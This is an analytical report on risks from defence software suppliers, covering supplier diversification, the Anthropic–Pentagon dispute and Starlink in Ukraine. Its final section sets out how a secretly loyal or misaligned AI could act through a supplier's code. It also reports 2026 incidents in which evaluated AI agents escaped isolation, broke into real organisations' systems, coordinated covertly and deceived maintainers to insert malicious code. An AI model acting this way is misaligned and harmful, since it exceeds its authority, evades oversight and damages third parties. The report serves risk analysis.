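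| Time to reverse | Months or years | Probably days for bad data | Hours to days for the software, far longer for an intruder who has spread |

A compromised command platform can affect more of a military's forces than a compromised weapon can. The Maven Smart System serves every US combatant command, although isolated networks and slower release channels might keep one bad update from reaching them all. A fault in the F-35's shared data could affect the main fighter of several allies, but it would not affect their ships, artillery or air defences. A command platform may serve all of these.

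Compromised software and hardware differ even more in speed, although a patient attacker can narrow the gap. An altered chip might take ten years to spread through a fleet and then fail everywhere on a chosen date. The slow spread gives inspectors more time to find the chip, but if they miss it, the victims would have no more warning than from a bad software update.

A compromised command platform can misdirect weapons that work properly, for example by sending a missile the coordinates of the wrong building. In other respects the platform is less powerful. It can't stop a jet's engine, and its loss is easier to work around. A squadron with faulty engines has no alternative to them, while a headquarters that loses the platform can still pass orders by radio if its staff have practised doing so.

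Whether anyone notices a compromise depends mostly on what the attacker wants. Thousands of users would notice within minutes if a command platform crashed, but few would notice a small change in how it ranks targets. Sabotaged hardware could be just as hard to recognise in a fleet that spends more than half its time unfit for any mission, because a few extra failures would look normal.

One advantage of software is that investigators can compare copies. Every installation of a version should contain the same files, so a reviewer with a trustworthy original can check thousands of installations automatically. To detect altered chips, someone has to find and test the physical parts, and many of the F-35's electronic boxes come sealed. Comparing copies won't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier made the original, as it did at SolarWinds.

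Staff also have to be able to recognise tampering. In September 2026, GAO reported that staff in seven of 18 large Pentagon business-software programmes either did not know of training to spot fraud or tampering or had not taken any in two years, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*. The programmes handle administration, so the finding is only weak evidence about the people who run command software.

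Software is much quicker to repair than hardware if the supplier is a victim and still controls its release system. If the attacker also controls recalls, or if the supplier itself is hostile, the customer needs a clean copy that the supplier can't touch. Even if a fault took only two days to find and remove, it could affect nearly 700 strikes at the rate US forces struck targets in the war with Iran.

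On balance, a compromised command software supplier is more dangerous at the start of a war, when a force has the least time to recover. A compromised hardware supplier does the most damage during a long peace, as bad parts build up and nobody has reason to look for them.

### One supplier against five

A calculation shows what an armed force gains and loses by dividing its command software among several companies. Suppose that each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and that a compromise disables every unit the supplier serves. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real risk.

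With one supplier for the whole force, the chance of losing all command software in a year is 2 per cent. Suppose instead that five suppliers each serve a fifth of the force, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The force loses everything only if attackers compromise all five in the same year, which has a probability of 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. But the chance that attackers compromise none of them is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the force has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing at least a fifth of its command software.

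The figure of 3 in a billion is far too low, because suppliers are never fully independent. Many use the same cloud services, open-source code or security products. Suppose that 0.5 percentage points of each company's 2 per cent risk come from a component that all five share. If attackers compromise that component, all five fail together. The chance of all five failing rises to about 0.5 per cent, more than a million times higher, while the chance of at least one failing falls to about 7.8 per cent.

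| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in a year | Chance of losing something | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent suppliers | About 3 in a billion | 9.6% | 2% |
| Five suppliers that share a component | About 0.5% | About 7.8% | 2% |

The expected share lost is 2 per cent in every case, because each unit still relies on a supplier with a 2 per cent risk. Dividing the work among five companies makes total loss less likely but partial loss more likely. Over ten years, the force with one supplier would have about an 18 per cent chance of losing everything at least once. With five suppliers and a shared component, that chance would be about 5 per cent, but the force would more likely than not suffer some loss.

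Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the share of the force affected. If one fifth of a force loses its command software, the rest can cover for it, but if the whole force does, it might lose the war. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, a total loss is 25 times as bad as the loss of a fifth. With the harm from a total loss set at 100, the expected harm per year is 2 with one supplier, about 0.4 with five independent suppliers and about 0.8 with five that share a component. On this assumption, dividing the software among five suppliers is clearly worthwhile.

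However, using more suppliers can make spying easier. If five suppliers' systems each held a copy of the same war plan, an attacker would need to break into only one of them to steal it. The yearly risk to the plan would rise from 2 per cent with one supplier to 9.6 per cent with five independent ones. An armed force therefore has some reason to prefer one well-guarded system if it mainly fears theft, and several if it mainly fears sabotage.

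The attacks may also be linked, because a hostile state can deliberately target all five companies and use what it learns from one against the next. The calculation treats compromises as separate accidents. GAO's 2018 findings suggest that such a campaign could work, since different weapons had the same weaknesses, such as default passwords in commercial software. Five suppliers that share such weaknesses give much less protection than five independent ones would.

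### Whether a large supplier is safer

The calculation also assumes that a supplier serving the whole force would be as well protected as one serving a fifth of it. In practice, a large supplier can afford more security staff, and the Pentagon can concentrate its testers on one product. The second advantage has grown now that the Pentagon has fewer testers, because with five suppliers they would have to divide their time among five platforms.

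A single supplier would have to cut its yearly risk from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to make total loss as unlikely as it is with the five suppliers that share a component. Its expected loss would then be much lower than theirs. Cutting the risk only to 1 per cent would still halve the expected loss, but total loss would be twice as likely as with the five.

A supplier to the whole force is also a more attractive target. An attacker might commit five years and a team of specialists to reach the whole American military, but not to reach a fifth of it. If this effort raised the single supplier's risk of compromise to 4 per cent, a total loss would be eight times as likely as with five suppliers, and the expected loss would be twice as high. The single supplier would still be safer only in its chance of any loss at all, at 4 per cent against 7.8 per cent.

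There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. CrowdStrike was large and expert but still sent out a faulty update, though that was an accident. GAO's 2018 review found weak passwords in weapons from the Pentagon's biggest programmes, whose contractors could presumably have afforded better security. These examples suggest that money buys less security than one might hope, but they don't show that smaller companies do better.

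Inspection totals don't show whether a large supplier is safer than a small one either, because they cover the whole industry. *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agency that checks how contractors protect classified information recorded 815 violations and 1,032 open vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2025, from more than 4,600 reviews. Nearly 60 per cent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system. A comparison by company size would help anyone deciding how many suppliers to have.

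Giving each unit a second system would lower the expected loss, but dividing the force among suppliers would not. If every headquarters could switch to another company's working system, it would lose command only when attackers had compromised both. If each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is 0.04 per cent. With the shared component it is about 0.5 per cent, almost all of it from that component. A force that paid for two systems would therefore get most of the benefit only if they had little code in common.

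## Can a supplier withhold or restrict its software, and can the state overrule it?

A company that sells software to an armed force can have three powers over that force, even if nobody has compromised the product. It can prohibit certain uses in its contract. It can switch the software off or make it work less well. It can also get its way in a dispute because the software would be too slow or expensive to replace. A company may have one of these powers without the others. For example, a supplier whose program runs on an isolated military network may be unable to switch it off, but the military could still need years to replace it.

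In 2022, SpaceX limited Starlink's coverage in parts of Ukraine during the fighting. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI models for two purposes, and the government expelled it as a supplier.

### Anthropic's two limits

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, to classified networks. Claude then powered the language tools in the Maven Smart System (MSS). CSIS reports that no other developer of leading AI models had yet put them on those networks, so the Pentagon had nothing similar to switch to.

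Anthropic's policy let defence customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving the target. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

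Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that surveillance law predated what AI can now do with data about Americans. The Pentagon answered that the law and elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

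The argument about weapons is partly technical, and tests could help settle it. A maker that knows how its model fails has good reason to warn a customer against using it for a particular task. The argument about surveillance is political, and the Pentagon has a stronger case there that a supplier should not set the rules. But a company can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy from someone else.

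The Pentagon also worried about who would decide in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

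On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

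On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations under two supply-chain laws on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

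On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. In April, the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for cyber defence. These contacts suggest that officials feared sabotage less than the designation implied, although the government could want Anthropic's help with cyber defence and still not want its model in a targeting system.

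### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures before it (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

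The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also threw out the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She said the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

Lin's ruling also describes how little control Anthropic had over Claude once the Pentagon installed it. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down an installed model, or see what users typed into it. The government did not rebut this evidence and largely dropped the argument. New versions of Claude also had to pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud companies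 before being used in operations.

On 25 September, the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law, section 4713 of the general procurement code. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the others on the law's list.

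The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two rulings are also compatible on the facts, because Anthropic could train Claude to refuse a task before delivering the model but could not access a classified network to stop it afterwards. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

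A supplier can therefore restrict how its model is used in advance by training it to refuse certain tasks. Tests before installation can find many such refusals, but only on tasks the testers think to try. The Pentagon had some reason to worry about this, though there is no published evidence that a refusal by Claude ever disrupted a military operation.

The Washington ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review argues that the government could now call a supplier a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or because it can push software updates. Palantir and Anduril update their products all the time, so on this reading the Pentagon could use the law against either.

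On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling turns a law meant for hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

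For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the California ruling still blocks the wider measures. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that a contractor has to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* that Palantir still works with Anthropic. Hegseth's original ban would have forbidden this.

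### How long it took to replace Claude

On 4 March, Reuters reported that many of the prompts and workflows in MSS relied on Anthropic's technology. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software, but Reuters could not determine how long this would take.

Part of the work was connecting another model to classified networks. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on a few other models, because connecting them to these protected systems takes a lot of work. He promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one model.

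Palantir also had to check that each workflow still worked. Suppose a prompt makes Claude return a list of coordinates, which another program puts on a map. A different model given the same prompt might add a sentence of explanation, and the mapping program might fail to read the list. That mistake is easy to find, but it would be harder to notice that a new model summarises intelligence reports slightly less accurately, because each summary could still look reasonable.

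Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying the MSS work had moved "months ago". The 180-day limit had run out at the start of September, so the full removal took longer than planned, perhaps partly because of the court cases. Michael was then aiming to finish by the end of the month.

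On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

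Toh and Mullins wrote two weeks later that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The press reports they cite on the Pentagon's struggle to remove Claude are from March, so those reports are weak evidence about October. Michael's and Sankar's statements are more recent, but both men had reasons to say the change had gone well. Michael also said MSS users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Accuracy matters more than speed when choosing what to strike, but nobody has published a test comparing how accurately these models do the work Claude did in MSS.

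Changing suppliers may not have ended the argument over limits either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are close to the two limits that led the Pentagon to expel Anthropic. The contract wording may leave the Pentagon more room to decide what counts as a breach, and the newer deals appear to give it more control, according to Toh and Mullins. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell how much control the Pentagon gained.

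### Starlink's restrictions in Ukraine

SpaceX can decide where Starlink terminals work and can cut off an area while troops are using them there, because every connection passes through the company's own network. Anthropic lacked this power over Claude.

In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones because it had never intended the service as a weapon. The facts of the two best-known cases, both from 2022, are less certain.

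The first concerns Ukraine's counteroffensive that autumn. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered his staff to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service, and Ukrainian troops then failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if Musk gave the order, it is hard to know whether the operation would have succeeded with Starlink working.

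The other case is a Ukrainian attack with explosive drone boats on the Russian fleet near Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that the restriction had already been in place. The correction matters for judging Musk's conduct, because declining to extend a service is different from cutting off people who are using it, but the result was much the same for the crews steering the boats.

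Ukraine had little power to overrule SpaceX because the company was American and Ukraine had no comparable network to move to, so it kept using Starlink. In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A paying government can demand terms about coverage, which was harder when much of the service depended on donations. A contract would not prevent a sudden cutoff, though it would give the customer a legal claim afterwards.

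### What the government's legal powers achieved

| Power | How the government used it against Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing other suppliers | Moved classified work to other companies' models | Palantir said the change was complete by October 2026 |
| Presidential order | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Agencies began removing Claude the same day; the California court later found the order unlawful |
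| Section 3252 | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The California court struck the designation down |
| Section 4713 | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The Washington court upheld the designation; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened to use it | Anthropic still refused |
| Security clearance | No reported use | – |
| Data rights | No reported use | – |

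Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from MSS, because Claude reached MSS through Palantir. The supply-chain laws let the Pentagon exclude a company that sells through another contractor. Officials could have reviewed each use of Claude separately, but the Washington court accepted their decision to exclude Claude entirely as quicker and more certain. It also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps the law requires before a designation, reasoning that they would not have changed the outcome.

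The government could expel Anthropic, but none of these measures made the company supply Claude without the two limits, as the Pentagon had first asked it to.

The Defense Production Act is the main law that might let the government overrule a supplier. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. It works best for products that companies already make, such as steel or medical masks. It is much less clear that the government could use it to make a company rewrite its contract terms or train a new model. A company's engineers could also comply slowly or badly, and officials might struggle to tell whether a model performed poorly because of the engineers' reluctance or because the technical problem was difficult.

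Outright seizure would be harder still. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, evidently takes the possibility seriously. On 3 March, he warned that technology companies could have their technology nationalised if they "screw the military".

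Security clearances give the government a slower form of control. Anthropic got its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Withdrawing it would have kept the company out of new classified work but would not have removed the copies of Claude already installed. Vetting also makes suppliers harder to replace, because a newcomer's staff may have to wait more than a year to start.

Data rights, which set what the government may do with software it has paid for, could matter more in a dispute with Palantir. The government can usually copy code and hand it to another company to maintain if public money paid for all of its development, but when it buys commercial software it normally gets the same kind of licence as other customers. The published record suggests that Palantir owns the platform MSS is built on, so the Pentagon probably could not give the code to a rival.

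### A dispute with Palantir or Anduril

Removing Claude was easier than removing MSS would be, because Palantir did much of the work. Palantir had built MSS so that it could, in principle, use different models, and it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have to replace the company that runs MSS while its forces were still using the system.

Reconnecting the data sources alone would take a new supplier a long time. US Central Command used 179 sources in 2024. If the supplier had ten teams, and each team needed a month to connect and test one source, the work would take about 18 months. This estimate is only illustrative, since some connections would take a day and others much longer. The work would go faster if the Pentagon owns the interfaces, which it does according to a Marine Corps message.

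Moving to several AI models makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one model maker, but it may make Palantir more important. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that agencies can train Nemotron models on their own data and keep the results, including the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). No supplier can withdraw a model that an agency holds this way. But in the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the agency runs the model on Palantir's platform and receives updates through Apollo, Palantir's delivery system. The Pentagon could then find it very hard to leave Palantir, even if it could change models in weeks.

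Palantir has little reason to start such a dispute, since it earns a great deal from the government and Karp has publicly sided with the military. Anduril, which was founded to sell weapons, has little reason to either. But a contract may last ten years, and a company can change its leaders or owners in that time, so the attitude of today's managers is a weak guarantee.

A supplier has the most power over an army when its product is slow to replace and it can switch that product off. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, but Anthropic could not switch it off, so it kept running in the meantime, reportedly even in the war with Iran. If Anthropic had been able to shut Claude down and had done so on 28 February, MSS would have lost its language tools at the start of that war. SpaceX's service in Ukraine met both conditions, and Kyiv had to accept the company's decisions.

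Where MSS runs on isolated networks that military staff control, it is closer to Claude than to Starlink. If Palantir stopped cooperating, the installed copies would keep working, but without security patches. The Pentagon would have months to find a replacement, though probably not the years it might need. Where Palantir's own staff operate the system, the company could do harm much sooner by telling them to stop work.

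## How could an AI system come to act through a defence software supplier?

An AI system could act through a defence supplier if it could influence something the supplier delivers, such as its code, its updates or a model inside its product. Someone might be secretly directing the system, or it might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. In either case, the supplier's managers could be honest and unaware of what the system was doing.

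An AI-run supplier is a company where AI systems do most of the coding, review, releases or support, and people do little effective checking. An engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them is not an effective check. A company can hand these tasks to AI systems one at a time, and each task gives them a different kind of influence.

### The work a supplier can hand to AI

| What the AI does | What it could influence | Human check that remains |
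|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Whatever the new code controls, such as how MSS ranks launchers | Engineers who read and test the change |
| Reviews code | Which faults and harmful changes reach a release | Engineers who check a sample, and the customer's own tests |
| Runs releases and support | Which version each installation gets, its settings and any recalls | Staff who approve changes, and military operators who can block them |
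| Works inside the product | Summaries, answers and suggested courses of action | The analyst or commander who uses them |

An AI system that wrote the code that ranks strike assets by their time to the target could make one type of launcher look slower than it is, but only in rare conditions that the tests don't cover. An engineer who read the change carefully might catch it, but there may be too many changes to read that way. If ten engineers can each read 20 changes a day with care, they can check 200. If AI agents produce 1,000 a day, the engineers have to delay most of them or skim.

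A supplier could have AI review code alongside human reviewers, but this adds little protection if the AI reviewer has the same flaw as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose, using invented figures, that a human reviewer catches half of all deliberately harmful changes and an AI reviewer catches nine in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, only one harmful change in 20 gets past both. But if the AI reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the change, and shares its hidden aim, it might approve every harmful change, and the half that the human misses would get through.

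The risk of a harmful change getting through also depends on what happens after a reviewer rejects one. Harmful changes can look like ordinary bugs, so the reviewer may send the change back and let the author try again. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, an author that could try 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful change through. If the first rejection led to an investigation that stopped the author, the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

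Palantir's Apollo system already releases software with little human work, but it follows rules that administrators can read in advance. An AI agent is harder to predict because it can choose a different action each time. An agent with an operator's account could issue recalls and emergency commands, and a person could stop them only by noticing in time.

A model inside the product usually has less reach, but it is closer to the decision. It could leave a school out of a summary of what is near a target, and the analyst would notice only by checking the original sources. A supplier with such a model is not AI-run if people still write, review and release the rest of the software.

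These uses are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone. If AI writes, reviews and releases a software change, the change could reach a headquarters before any person has read it.

### How much AI does at Palantir and Anduril

Anthropic and Google publish the share of their code that AI writes. According to CSIS, many technology companies say that AI agents now do most of their software development, with human engineers overseeing them. A high share does not necessarily mean that a company is run by AI, because it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the code.

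No such figure has been published for MSS. CSIS found that neither the government nor its industry partners had said whether AI agents write, edit or test the system's code. The closest hint came in March 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that "Claude has a good use case on coding" while comparing several companies' models. CSIS inferred that the government was at least considering AI-written code, which is a lot to conclude from a general remark. Still, it would be surprising if a software company like Palantir used no AI in its programming.

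Palantir has been more open about AI in support work. Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's technology chief, talked about its "AI FDE" on an earnings call. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineer, Palantir's term for the staff who set up and adapt its software for customers. The name suggests an AI agent that does some of their work, but it doesn't show that such an agent works on MSS or can change anything there without a person's approval.

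Neither Palantir nor Anduril appears to have said what share of its code AI writes, or how much of that code a person reads before release. Anduril's practice matters as much as Palantir's, because Anduril leads NGC2's common data layer.

AI is most integrated into MSS itself. The system answers analysts' questions, and its Maven Agent Studio tool lets AI assistants use an organisation's own information and tools. With another tool, Maven Logic, users can build, test and release functions that rely on large language models, without writing code. A staff officer could therefore add a new function to MSS without being able to inspect how it works. CSIS bases its description of both tools on unpublished Palantir documents, which do not make clear who has to approve a function before other people use it.

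Faster targeting can also weaken human review. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the number of proposed targets rises this much and the number of analysts doesn't, analysts have less time to question each target the model proposes.

### The argument about hidden loyalties

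*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument about AI that secretly serves someone. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. Coup plotters normally need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle.

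Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves. Secret loyalty is the most relevant to a software supplier, because a customer could buy and test the product without discovering that loyalty.

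Someone who controls a model's training could teach it to advance their own interests but behave normally during tests. The armed forces might then test the model, find nothing wrong and put it to use. The model would act only when it received a signal or had an opportunity. If AI systems also do much of the work of training new models, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and fewer people would be able to notice.

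Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with autonomous weapons and other AI that is more capable than people at most work. A secretly loyal model could also act less directly, through a command software supplier. If it wrote Palantir's code, it could hide harmful instructions in ordinary software, and these would keep working even if nobody installed the model on a military network. Tests of the model inside MSS would not detect them.

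One reason to doubt the argument is that a loyalty both secret and dependable would be hard to create. It would have to survive later training and stay hidden from thousands of users, and the person behind it could not openly test whether it would work when needed. This is a good objection for today's models, which often fail to follow even open instructions consistently. It would be weaker for the more capable systems that Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

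The plan would also need colleagues to help or fail to notice, because training a large model leaves extensive records and involves many engineers, any of whom could report what they saw. A supplier that used models from several companies would also be harder to capture. The Pentagon has moved towards using several companies' models in MSS since it removed Claude. But having several models in the product would not protect against one model that wrote the platform's code.

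AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces its subject as people using AI to stage a coup. A misaligned AI system acting for itself could use the same access. The two dangers are connected because someone who relied on AI to seize power would have few people left to keep that AI under control. This risk might deter some plotters, but not all of them would judge it sensibly.

There appears to be no public case of a military using an AI model with a secret loyalty. The argument rests on what future systems could do, so it is a reason to look for hidden loyalties but not evidence that anyone has created one.

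### AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

There is much more evidence that AI agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyber attacks. The models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and notes that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

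The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into an account at another online service and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company.

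The agents' break-in at OpenAI, the company that was running them, may be the more worrying part for a defence supplier. If a supplier's own coding agents compromised its build system, they could alter its products from inside, as the attackers did at SolarWinds.

On 27 June, before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had first emerged more than two months before the breach. The tool worked, but staff underestimated what the alert meant. Staff at a military supplier under pressure to release an update could easily make the same mistake.

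OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another. A company that used the same AI model to write its code, review it and watch for intrusions would lack that independence.

The incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to CyberScoop, the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed similar signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, while the newest of the three, an unreleased model, stopped.

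According to press reports, at least two of the three organisations learned from outsiders that an AI agent had been in their systems. CyberScoop reports that two had not detected the intrusions before someone contacted them, while The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none of the three had detected them.

Human error contributed to these cases. By September, Anthropic had counted a fourth incident, and it explained in a follow-up that month that the same evaluation partner had built all the tests. Someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched its records for similar behaviour. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second scan, by Claude, found no other case as severe. This result is reassuring, but it depends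 partly on one of Anthropic's models judging the conduct of others.

In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the government health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### An attempted supply-chain attack

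The case closest to a supplier's work occurred in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in the test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Many companies build their products partly from open-source code, so an attack like this could reach their customers.

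AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

The attack failed because a human maintainer of the project rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But the agents had been active for up to three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring, since the test had no live monitoring of its own. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

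### AISI's simulated tests

AISI then built simulations to find out whether the attack had been a fluke. It gave models difficult cyber challenges, with clear limits on what they could attack, and measured how often they tried to get malicious code into software outside those limits. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. Other AI models simulated the test models' surroundings, so nobody outside the test was at risk.

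| Model | Developer | Runs with an attack, September 2026 | Runs with an attack, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 29.2% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6.3% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | – | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |

Help Net Security reported the September figures, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the November ones. The figures count attempts to deliver malicious code. Some runs ended before the model could make an attempt, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

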